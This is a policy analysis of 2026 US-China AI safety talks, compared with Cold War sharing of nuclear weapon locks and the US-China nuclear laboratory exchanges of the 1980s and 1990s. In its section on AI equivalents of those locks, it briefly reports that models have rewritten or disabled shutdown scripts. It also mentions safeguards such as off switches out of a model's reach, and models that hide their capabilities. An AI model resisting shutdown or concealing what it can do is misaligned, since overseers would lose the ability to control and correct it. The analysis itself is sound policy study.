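Because Bessent and He led the talks, proposals on AI could reach the presidents quickly. Bessent is a cabinet member and He is a vice-premier, and the two prepare the presidents' summits. The officials who led the Geneva delegations in 2024 were more junior. Bessent discussed his notification proposal with He on 20 September, and the presidents agreed at their summit that week to create a channel. Lower-ranking diplomats might have needed months to get the same idea to a president.

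The disadvantage is that Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs, farm purchases and market access. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said in September that follow-up work would continue within the trade consultations, which makes it easy to tie AI safety measures to trade concessions. Suppose China offers to name the office that will run its end of the incident channel, in return for a lower tariff on its batteries. An American trade negotiator might think the tariff cut a small concession, but agreeing to it would teach China that it can trade safety measures for economic benefits, and give it a reason to hold back the next measure.

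Chips are the most tempting thing to trade. According to Huxiu, Greer said that American chip export controls were not on the agenda in September. Roytburg, however, described looser controls as one of Xi's main requests that week. These accounts could both be true, since Xi can ask for looser controls even if American officials keep the subject off the formal agenda.

A breakdown in the trade talks could also end the AI talks. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the two countries start raising tariffs again, Bessent and He may have no friendly meeting at which to discuss AI.

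So far the AI talks have continued despite disputes over technology. He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent only 12 days after the American agencies made public accusations about distillation. China has suspended other talks with the United States over disputes less closely related to the subject of those talks. Perhaps this time it did not want to risk the coming summit.

Bessent and He also lack the authority to carry out much of what they discuss. The American government's centre for testing AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, and neither man has any military command, which matters for the agreement Bessent announced next.

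### The chip rule before Shenzhen

Chinese state media objected to the American approach before the presidents met again. China Daily's editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed talks on AI but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

Four days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi were due to meet that Thursday. The timing may have been due to domestic politics. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with a woman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, but the episode had put pressure on the administration to look strict about chips.

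Despite the rule, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport. Ng reported that he had not done this for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The two presidents then talked for an hour on 19 November. In his opening remarks Trump spoke about oil shipments, Iran, the trade balance and American farmers. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy.

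The presidents' public positions on AI had not changed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared on the day they met, and its headline would also have fit their September summit.

### The reported agreement on military decisions

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said in a CNBC television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the most ambitious result of the 2026 talks, and Bessent called it one of the major achievements of the trip.

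AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted Bessent describing the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning. The table applies each version to three cases. In the first, an AI-controlled gun on a warship shoots down an incoming missile by itself. In the second, a commander orders an attack and the drones then choose their own targets. The third is the Chinese cargo ship case, if the boarding had gone ahead.

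| Bessent's words | The ship's gun | The drones | The false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as involvement | Forbidden, unless the commander's order counts as involvement | Allowed |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed, since one shot in defence is not a major action | Depends on the size of the attack | Allowed |
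| No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed, because a human ordered the attack | Allowed |

The strictest version would affect weapons that armed forces want to build or already use. The loosest would hardly limit them, because a human already orders almost every major operation. No version would have prevented the boarding of the cargo ship, since humans asked for the report, believed it and ordered the operation. The senior analyst who stopped it was more useful than any rule requiring human involvement, because the analyst checked the evidence.

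China's account differs. In the official readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication on the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as an agreement between the presidents. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, and Wang had repeated them in October. The phrase is a standard Chinese formula, so it doesn't confirm a new military commitment.

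By early December China did not appear to have confirmed the agreement in any other statement, whereas after the Lima meeting both governments published the same sentence. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Xi may have said something general about human control, which Bessent then described as a firmer commitment. Or Xi may have agreed to more in private, before the Chinese armed forces had settled on wording they could accept. China may also prefer to leave the commitment unwritten while it develops its own autonomous weapons. The first explanation is a guess, but it seems the most likely because it fits the readout and accounts for Bessent's shifting wording.

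McGuire predicted that neither country would accept such a limit outside nuclear weapons, and Bessent's announcement does not yet disprove this. McGuire would be wrong if China published the strictest version and both militaries then changed how they used their weapons.

Bessent insisted the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". But in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He also said the new rule had limited Chinese access to chips abroad.

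### The November round and the Miami summit

The White House had promised another exchange in the new dialogue by November. According to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state media account Yuyuan Tantian, an unnamed person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in the next round. The account expected three subjects: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give China and other countries a larger voice in AI governance. The third would conflict with Kratsios's objection to global governance.

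There is no public sign that such a round took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, had a caption that still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. The Chinese Commerce Ministry did announce that the Board of Trade, the new body for tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. It would have been easy to announce an AI round the same way.

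Whether the two governments kept the deadline depends partly on what the White House meant by an "exchange". Yonhap took the word to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. On that reading, whatever Trump and Xi said about AI met the deadline, though their hour together also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan. But the person involved in the Chinese negotiations had said that the two sides planned to take up specific problems, which sounds more like a working session between officials. They may have held one in private, but neither government had published any results by early December.

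Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The G20 is unlikely to adopt rules on AI, because the United States has asked it not to govern the technology, as Stan reported. The presidents could still use their meeting to name the offices that will run the incident channel, or publish an agreed sentence on military decisions. They will also have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the trade truce, which expires less than four weeks later.

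## How the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear weapon locks

Bessent and He are trying to make a rival's dangerous technology safer without helping the rival compete, as American officials tried to do with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The safeguard then was the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Americans shared only the idea of the lock, and they did much of this in public. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety often cite the case, but they tend to describe it as a secret gift of technology.

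### How the locks work

The explosives around a bomb's core need a strong electrical pulse to set them off. An early PAL interrupted the circuits that prepare this pulse. Entering the right code closed a switch, which let the crew arm the weapon. *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (US Department of State, 1975) describes PALs as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls", which means they backed up the guards, the rules and the chain of command. PALs protect against misuse by people. Separate devices, such as components that fail early in a fire so that the bomb can't go off, protect against accidents.

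The Americans first wanted locks because they worried that allies could use American nuclear weapons without permission. A team inspecting NATO bases found an aircraft on a German runway with a German pilot in the cockpit and working American nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

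In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order.

The earliest locks were three-digit combination locks, some of which blocked the space where a firing component had to go. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes came next. A thief with tools and some time could have wired around these early switches, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon. In 1961 Livermore Laboratory also started work on a lock that would ruin the weapon if anybody tampered with it, and by 1964 its scientists had shown that this was possible.

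The later PALs accept six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. They can also hold several codes, so headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and keep the rest locked. If someone tampers with one of these weapons, it has to go back to the factory. An engineer has to know a good deal about the warhead to fit one of these locks, whereas anyone can understand an early PAL from a one-sentence description.

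### How the idea reached Moscow

American officials had reason to care about accidents with other countries' weapons, because they had seen how easily people could mistake an accident with their own for an attack. The US Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records a conversation held four weeks after a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons lost a wing over North Carolina in January 1961. One worry was that a bomb might explode by accident beside the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, near Omaha, and that an aircraft commander at a base 40 miles away could see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the United States was under attack. An accidental explosion of a stray Soviet weapon would be even easier to mistake for an attack, and American locks could not prevent it.

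Between 1961 and 1963, the idea of the locks reached Moscow by several routes. An article in the Saturday Evening Post presented it to several million American readers. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks and other steps the United States was taking to make war less likely at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Americans also mentioned the idea to Soviet contacts in private, including at the Pugwash conference of 1963 and at a meeting in Chicago.

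Retellings often leave out the public announcement. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), for example, states that the United States "shared technology with even its key rival". That fairly describes what happened with Russia in the 1990s, but in 1962 the United States withheld the circuit designs and the methods for protecting the locks against tampering, and publicly announced the rest.

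Because the Americans published the idea, Soviet engineers could read about it without asking for help, and nobody in Moscow had to admit that Soviet weapons lacked locks. The Americans didn't need a Soviet promise in return, so the two sides had nothing to negotiate or verify. But a Soviet analyst might have missed a Pentagon lawyer's speech or dismissed it as propaganda. An American scientist whom the analyst's colleagues already knew could address both problems by raising the idea privately.

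The American example was also less complete than a Soviet reader might have assumed. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963, eight months after McNaughton's speech, officials were still putting off a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles. (Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that the well-known story that the missiles' secret code was later set to eight zeros confuses PALs with a different control, which blocks the launch of a missile rather than the arming of its warhead.) In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

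### The objections in Washington

Some American officials thought safer Soviet weapons might make the Soviet Union more dangerous. In 1962 the Soviets guarded against unauthorised use partly by storing warheads apart from their missiles, which was cumbersome and slowed any launch. If Soviet leaders came to trust a lock, they could leave the warheads on the missiles and keep the whole force on higher alert.

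The American armed forces' experience supported this argument. They had resisted PALs for years, and gave in partly because locks would let them spread their weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. It was reasonable to expect Soviet generals to see the same advantage.

Secrecy was also a problem, because a PAL is part of a nuclear weapon and most of its details were classified. Any administration that helped the Soviets with their weapons two months after the Cuban missile crisis could expect trouble if Congress thought it had given something away.

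The United States shared the information despite these objections, probably because it was giving away so little. A description of a coded switch doesn't show anyone how to build a better bomb. A public speech about American precautions was also far easier to defend at home than a secret transfer. The Soviets were likely to want their missiles on high alert with or without locks, and an unauthorised launch would kill Americans in either case. Soviet missiles were kept at much higher readiness by the end of the decade, but probably more because of fuels that could stay in the missile for years than because of locks.

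### Did the Soviets adopt the locks?

The fullest account of the Soviet side is the historian Mark Kramer's *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (1995). According to Kramer, the Soviet weapons in Cuba had no technical locks in October 1962. The Soviet commander, General Issa Pliev, had orders not to use them without Moscow's permission. On 26 October he apparently told Moscow that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and he asked for authority to prepare tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow allowed neither. Pliev obeyed, but if he and enough of his men had decided otherwise, no device would have stopped them. On the same day, Fidel Castro urged the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American troops landed.

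According to Kramer, the Soviet Union began building electronic blocking devices into its strategic missiles in the second half of the 1960s, and its tactical weapons had them by the early to mid-1970s. He attributes this to the fear Soviet leaders felt during the Cuban missile crisis, while a competing account holds that they learned from the Americans.

The dates fit both explanations, because McNaughton spoke less than two months after the crisis and the Soviet devices came several years later. Both may have contributed, since generals who had just worried about Pliev would have been unusually interested in an American speech about locks. Kramer cites no document for the dates of the Soviet devices, and he warns that the most important papers on Soviet nuclear command are in Moscow, where historians have had poor access to them.

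Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is also limited. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on Russia's arsenal, describes a launch order that carries release codes from the General Staff's command post to the missile launchers. According to the chapter's notes, there is "almost no information" about the Russian system, and the account relies mostly on one American book. The codes could also be a control that blocks a launch rather than a PAL in the strict sense.

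When the Soviet Union broke up, some officers in charge of strategic missiles and bombers in Ukraine swore loyalty to the new Ukrainian state. According to Sokov's *Controlling Soviet/Russian Nuclear Weapons in Times of Instability*, this gave Ukraine the ability to use the missiles and bombers, but reportedly not to arm the nuclear weapons. That is what one would expect if the weapons had locks and Moscow held the codes.

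However, Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on people watching other people. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a Soviet expert also emphasised control by people, telling a US Senate subcommittee that the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff all had to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, except in retaliation. But a country can have both locks and such rules, as the United States did.

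American officials reportedly approached the Soviet Union about PALs again in 1971 and found no interest. The Soviets may have had their own devices by then, or may not have wanted American engineers near their warheads.

There is fairly good evidence that the Soviet Union eventually used coded controls of some sort, but the evidence that it got the idea from the United States is mostly that it began using them after the Americans told it about theirs.

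### Jeffrey Ding's explanation

The United States has helped some nuclear rivals to protect their weapons and refused others. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, tried to explain the difference. Scholars had usually pointed to politics, or to the fear of spreading knowledge about weapons. Ding, a political scientist, argued that it also depends on how complicated the safety device is. His argument has four steps:

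1. A government can share a simple device as a concept. Once Soviet engineers had heard of a coded switch in the arming circuit, they could design their own without meeting an American.
2. A concept is not enough for a complex device. To build a lock that ruins the warhead when someone tampers with it, engineers need to know how sensitive to make it and how to test it without wrecking good weapons. Much of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that passes through working together and that nobody can fully write down.
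3. Passing on tacit knowledge takes long conversations, which are risky for both sides. The engineer giving advice might reveal a secret about their own country's warheads. The engineer receiving it might suspect that the questions are espionage, or that the device contains a hidden way to disable the weapon.
4. Engineers who have worked together for years can manage these risks. They know which subjects the other side can't discuss, and they have learned how to give useful help without touching them.

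So the United States should be able to share simple devices with almost anyone, but complex ones only with countries whose engineers it already works with. Ding compared four cases, which the table arranges by how complex the device was and whether the two countries' engineers already worked together.

| | Little earlier cooperation between engineers | Strong earlier cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Soviet Union, 1961–63: shared | No case |
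| **Complex device** | China in the 1990s, and Pakistan after its 1998 tests: withheld | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

Each comparison varies only the complexity of the device or the strength of cooperation. Cooperation was weak throughout the left-hand column, where the United States shared the simple device but not the complex ones. The devices in the bottom row were all complex, and the United States shared them only where the engineers already knew each other.

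The Russian case is the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which the two governments agreed to in December 1994. It let weapons scientists from both countries trade unclassified technical information on protecting warheads from accidents and theft. American and Soviet scientists had already measured the power of nuclear tests at each other's test sites in 1988, and the heads of the main weapons laboratories had visited one another in 1992.

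The Americans had good reason to worry about Russian warheads. Sokov describes reports that Azerbaijani nationalists tried to seize tactical nuclear weapons near Baku in January 1990. According to an anonymous participant, a crowd blocked the runway to stop bombers from flying the weapons out, and armed men were on their way in trucks or buses. One bomber fired its cannon into the concrete, moving the fire towards the crowd until people scattered and the aircraft could take off. The military then pulled tactical weapons out of most of the other Soviet republics, so hastily that some storage sites exceeded their warhead limits and record-keeping suffered.

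Pakistan had a similar need. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might get hold of one. The United States paid for equipment and training to guard Pakistan's nuclear sites but did not share its advanced locks. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch. The two countries' weapons engineers had no history of working together that might have eased such suspicions.

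RAND draws a similar lesson about earlier contact, but it attributes the American success in sharing PALs with the Soviet Union to that contact. According to Ding, earlier contact explains the success with Russia in the 1990s but not the one in 1961–63, when the device was simple enough to share without it.

### How well the argument holds up

Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and politics is the obvious one. By 1994 the Cold War was over and the United States was already paying to secure Russia's weapons. Good relations between the governments could have produced both the friendships between scientists and the willingness to share, in which case the friendships mattered less than they seem to.

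Pakistan is the best answer to this objection, but it is also the weakest case in the set. Pakistan was an American partner in the war in Afghanistan after 2001, so politics should have favoured sharing, yet the United States held back. However, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping any other country to acquire nuclear weapons, and it recognises Russia as a nuclear power but not Pakistan. According to RAND, American policymakers also feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, the objection that had failed in 1962. For these two reasons, the United States might have refused even if the engineers had been old friends. China is a fairer comparison with Russia because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear power.

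The distinction between simple and complex devices also partly reflects what the United States counted as sharing. In 1962 it described an idea and left the engineering to the Soviets. It could have described the idea of a tamper-proof lock to Pakistan in the same way, and by then Pakistani scientists could read about it in American books. Pakistan lacked detailed help, which the Soviets hadn't received in 1962 either. A stricter test would need a case in which the United States gave detailed help with a simple device, or withheld even the idea of a complex one.

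Ding also relied mainly on American documents and interviews. These can show why American officials agreed or refused to share, but they are weak evidence about whether Soviet engineers used the idea or how much Pakistan would have accepted.

Still, the claim about tacit knowledge is plausible whatever one thinks of the four cases. Someone has to explain a complicated safeguard to the people who will build it, and anyone afraid of saying too much will explain it badly.

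### Is there a lock for AI?

Jason Matheny, who served on the US National Security Commission on AI and later became president of RAND, has called for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link that the United States could share with its rivals. The commission called for something similar. A safeguard that stopped a Chinese AI system from acting without authorisation would protect Americans too.

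Some AI safeguards resemble the early locks. A laboratory can require two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. A power company can make an AI agent wait for a code from a human operator before it switches anything off. An engineer can put the switch that cuts a model's network connection somewhere the model can't reach. Each takes a sentence to explain, and a Chinese company could set it up without American help.

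Safeguards inside the model are more like the later locks. Developers have to train a model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, however the user rephrases them. They may also want to know whether a model is hiding what it can do. Engineers learn to judge training data and test results by doing this work, so Ding's argument implies that sharing that skill would take trust and long contact.

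Sharing AI safety techniques would also carry a risk that sharing PALs didn't. RAND points out that several of these techniques can make models more capable or more useful to a rival government, whereas a better lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to avoid harm or to follow the Communist Party's ideology. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips. The old worry about higher alert also applies. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes that let people drive faster, since the Chinese armed forces might give more important jobs to an AI system they could control better, even if it was still unreliable.

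AI safeguards differ from nuclear weapon locks in other ways. China's own safety framework describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script, whereas a bomb can't tamper with its lock. Governments also own all their nuclear weapons and can order a lock for each one, but they can't do that for every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The equivalent of the later locks would be a published model that became useless when someone tried to remove its safeguards.

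The biggest difference may be that the simple ideas are no longer new. In 1962, Soviet engineers could hear an idea in a speech that they might not have considered. Chinese scientists have signed statements on red lines for AI and helped to write tests for them, so they would learn little from an American speech recommending human approval or an off switch. Most of what American engineers could still teach them is complicated. On Ding's theory, the two countries' engineers would first need to build trust on subjects where a slip would do little harm. American and Soviet scientists had six years between their joint test measurements and the warhead agreement. Chinese models are only months behind, so most of the secrets at stake in AI would stop mattering long before six years had passed.

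## Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists spent two decades getting to know one another, then lost contact within months in 1999. Their exchanges are the closest precedent for the AI talks because they involved the same two countries and an equally sensitive subject, and few people outside the laboratories knew much about them. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States built the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He is well informed but not neutral, since he helped to start the exchange programme and still defends it.

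### How the weapons scientists met

In July 1978 a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos, and Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Yang had a friend at the laboratory, Ray Nix, from their time as young researchers in Copenhagen. Yang was also close to the scientists who had built China's bomb, though few people knew this, even in China, until an obituary described it in 2022. Over the next 16 years he introduced these scientists to the leaders of Los Alamos.

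In January 1979, Harold Agnew, who had hosted the delegation as the laboratory's director, met another Chinese physicist at a Washington reception. The physicist was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on the Chinese bomb, but Agnew did not know who he was. When Wang asked about his interests, Agnew said "defense science", and Wang replied that it was nice.

Yang then invited Agnew to China. Agnew lectured at Fudan in 1980 and agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In 1982, as a private citizen, he became the first Westerner to visit it. He walked through the tunnels, watched the drilling and took pieces of rock home for Los Alamos to analyse. The type of rock affects how much of an explosion's energy turns into seismic waves, so the samples could help American analysts estimate the power of Chinese tests from the tremors.

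Agnew's hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States had publicly described 20 years earlier. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a position Agnew thought very short-sighted.

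The legal reason was weak. The treaty counted China as a nuclear power because it had tested a bomb in 1964, even though China had not yet joined the treaty in 1982. The treaty also did not stop the United States from working with Russia on warhead safety in the 1990s.

### What the visitors saw

In June 1988 Yang brought five scientists to Los Alamos from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They included Yu Min, often called the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Two years later John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, visited Lop Nur and several of the academy's sites with four other Americans. Hopkins and his wife Adele were weapons scientists, while the other three knew about nuclear weapons but had ties to American intelligence analysis. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only the Hopkinses were full weapons scientists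 and still gave the group extraordinary access. China may have done so because Americans who had toured the test tunnels were less likely to underrate its weapons.

In February 1994 General Qian Shaojun, from the military commission that oversaw the academy, toured the three American weapons laboratories with Hu Side, who soon became the academy's director. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for Hopkins's visit to Lop Nur. The Energy Department refused, although Soviet scientists had measured an American test in Nevada six years earlier.

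Hecker went to China that March and again in October. He had seen poorly protected nuclear material in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed, and he wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". That spring his laboratory had also concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. The warheads did not seem to be "one-point safe". A warhead is one-point safe if there is no significant nuclear explosion when its conventional explosive goes off at a single point, for example after being dropped.

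In October the academy's scientists showed Hecker laboratories hidden in the hills near Mianyang, in Sichuan, and even discussed the Tiananmen Square protests. They said China needed a few more nuclear tests, which they described as safety improvements, before it signed a test ban. They did not say that the academy was carrying out one of those tests at Lop Nur that week, and Hecker learned of it only later. The hosts' explanation was incomplete at best. According to a recent history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of more advanced warheads. China did not claim to have tested a device with safer explosives until July 1996.

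### The laboratory programme

Yang had advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". The academy's director could approve a scientist's visit himself, but an official's visit would have to go through the military commission.

The US State Department approved contacts between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in July 1994 and set up an oversight group from six government bodies. The group allowed work on protecting nuclear material, monitoring it, verifying a test ban and modelling the atmosphere, and later added export controls. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) described the programme while it was still running. Nancy Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia National Laboratories, called it unofficial because no government officials took part in the exchanges, though officials on both sides supervised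 them closely. Each country paid its own costs.

The main project was a demonstration at the Beijing institute in July 1998 of how to protect, control and account for nuclear material. The Chinese supplied a vault, the material, and instruments that measure it without opening the containers or altering their contents. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer that displayed entries and alarms, and accounting software. Such a system helps detect theft by insiders. If an employee removes some plutonium from a container, guards at the gate might miss it, but the entry log records who was in the vault, and the next measurement no longer matches the accounts.

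In August 1997 the Americans also ran a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists help a government decide which nuclear equipment to bar from export. Eighteen people from the academy traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, and one academy representative concluded that "the government has to listen to us" because its scientists knew which technologies mattered.

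The Chinese turned down a joint study of mining tremors that was meant to help scientists tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's tests feared the data would let others work out how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable, since Agnew had taken rock home from Lop Nur to learn much the same thing.

The Americans took elaborate precautions. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University assessment, describes them in a chapter by Marco Di Capua, who handled Chinese affairs in the arms control group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Counterintelligence staff checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and questioned American travellers when they returned. Delegations to China moved as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if some members knew Chinese. The American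 embassy in Beijing had to approve each trip. The organisers listed false accusations of spying among the risks to participants. Even at its peak, the programme employed only the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three American laboratories.

Hecker thought the supervision was stifling. The programme grew to include civilian laboratories in both countries, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons designers and could not follow up on the scientific subjects Hecker had discussed with them in Mianyang.

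### What each country gained

Chinese nuclear security improved, but much of the credit belongs to civilian cooperation that began in 1984, a decade before the laboratory programme. By July 1994 five Chinese specialists had completed long stays at American laboratories to study how to measure and track nuclear material. According to Hecker, they laid the foundation for China's national system and applied it first to the country's two nuclear power plants. He has made some 40 visits to the Beijing institute and other Chinese sites since 1994, and says the lax practices he first saw have changed dramatically. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* attributes better security in the United States, Russia and China to both cooperation and the countries' own efforts.

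The evidence is weaker for the military sites, where China keeps its warheads. Hecker believes cooperation greatly improved security there too, because the weapons academy learned from the civilian institute. But he is not sure how much the military side adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it.

The United States also learned a great deal about Chinese weapons work. According to Johnston and colleagues, the only specific purpose of the 1980s contacts was to increase American knowledge of a little-known programme. Hecker wrote that the October 1994 visit gave Americans insight "far beyond anything the U.S. had ever been given". Prindle reported that American embassy staff regarded the export workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

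The Chinese also learned from the exchanges. Hecker thinks they cared more about how the United States ran a weapons laboratory than about particular American designs. This included how it recruited from universities, checked computer models against experiments and did basic science alongside secret work. China later rebuilt its academy along similar lines, with its own graduate school and large research facilities. Rules about classified documents could not have kept the Chinese from learning this. But much of it probably reached them through published research and scientists who had trained at American universities, so the laboratory programme accounted for at most a small part of what they learned.

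### Why the Americans still withheld the locks

The academy's scientists said in 1994 that they wanted to work on the safety and security of warheads. Hecker recommended the subject to the Energy Department, but the State Department limited the programme to nuclear material and preventing proliferation.

Ding argues that the United States refused to share locks with China in the 1990s because the two countries' engineers did not trust each other, so each side feared exposing weaknesses in its own weapons. China's refusal to join the mining study shows that this fear was real, and Hecker planned to begin with basic science because he thought warhead safety would require more trust. The 1982 refusal also fits this explanation. The two governments were on fairly good terms then because both opposed the Soviet Union, but their weapons engineers had barely met.

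But officials refused both times. Agnew wanted to help in 1982. In 1994 scientists on both sides were willing to discuss the subject, but many in Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department also did not want the public to think the United States was supporting China's nuclear weapons, according to Johnston and colleagues. Better relations between engineers would not have removed this worry about audience costs.

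Politics therefore probably explains the 1990s refusal better than Ding's theory does, although the theory explains why approval alone would not have been enough. American officials also restricted the contacts through which the engineers might have built that trust. The refusal may also have achieved little. Los Alamos suspected in 1994 that China had already received help with locks from Russia.

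### The Cox report

The programme's troubles began in 1998, when the House of Representatives set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also began investigating suspected spying at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with a Chinese document containing classified details of the W88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles.

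The public version of the committee's report, released on 25 May 1999, alleged that China had stolen design information for the neutron bomb and every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. *The Cox Report and the US - China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) reproduced the committee's charges against the exchanges. The committee wrote that the Chinese academy's managers had made at least two trips to American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence". It said these visits let the Chinese meet American weapons scientists outside official sessions and choose people to target. It also accused Chinese scientists of misleading the Americans about their aims and technical progress.

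A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said two days later that China had never stolen nuclear secrets from any country, the Arms Control Association reported. Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report* noted that John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, had issued a highly critical statement on the day of the release.

Johnston and colleagues disputed the charges. They said the committee's only evidence for the W88 theft was the informant's document, which did not show where the information had leaked. They also said the committee's report did not separate what China had stolen from what it had worked out for itself or read in public sources. Officials had approved every subject in the laboratory programme in advance, they said, and no discussion came close to helping China's weapons. They found no evidence that Chinese scientists visiting the United States had behaved differently from American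 scientists abroad, which is a fair point given who had travelled with Hopkins in 1990. However, Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the programme, worked for one of the accused laboratories.

A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information on American warheads by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might help with safety, arms control and nonproliferation.

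So the critics could not deny that spying had occurred, but the committee never connected it to the laboratory programme. A connection is unlikely for the W88, because the informant appeared in 1995 and the programme's workshops began only in 1996, though a leak during the earlier visits remains possible. The charge that Chinese scientists misled their American colleagues looks stronger now than it did in 1999, since the academy had said nothing to Hecker about its test.

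The committee complained that the government had never weighed the benefits of exchanges at the weapons laboratories against their risks. Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not tried to do so either.

### How the contacts ended

China stopped the programme. In February 1999, after the committee's conclusions had begun to come out, Chinese officials told the American organisers that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. They postponed visits and withdrew from an arms control meeting at one of the laboratories. This ended plans to practise a test ban inspection, improve the accounting at a Chinese nuclear fuel plant and discuss how to verify a halt to producing bomb material.

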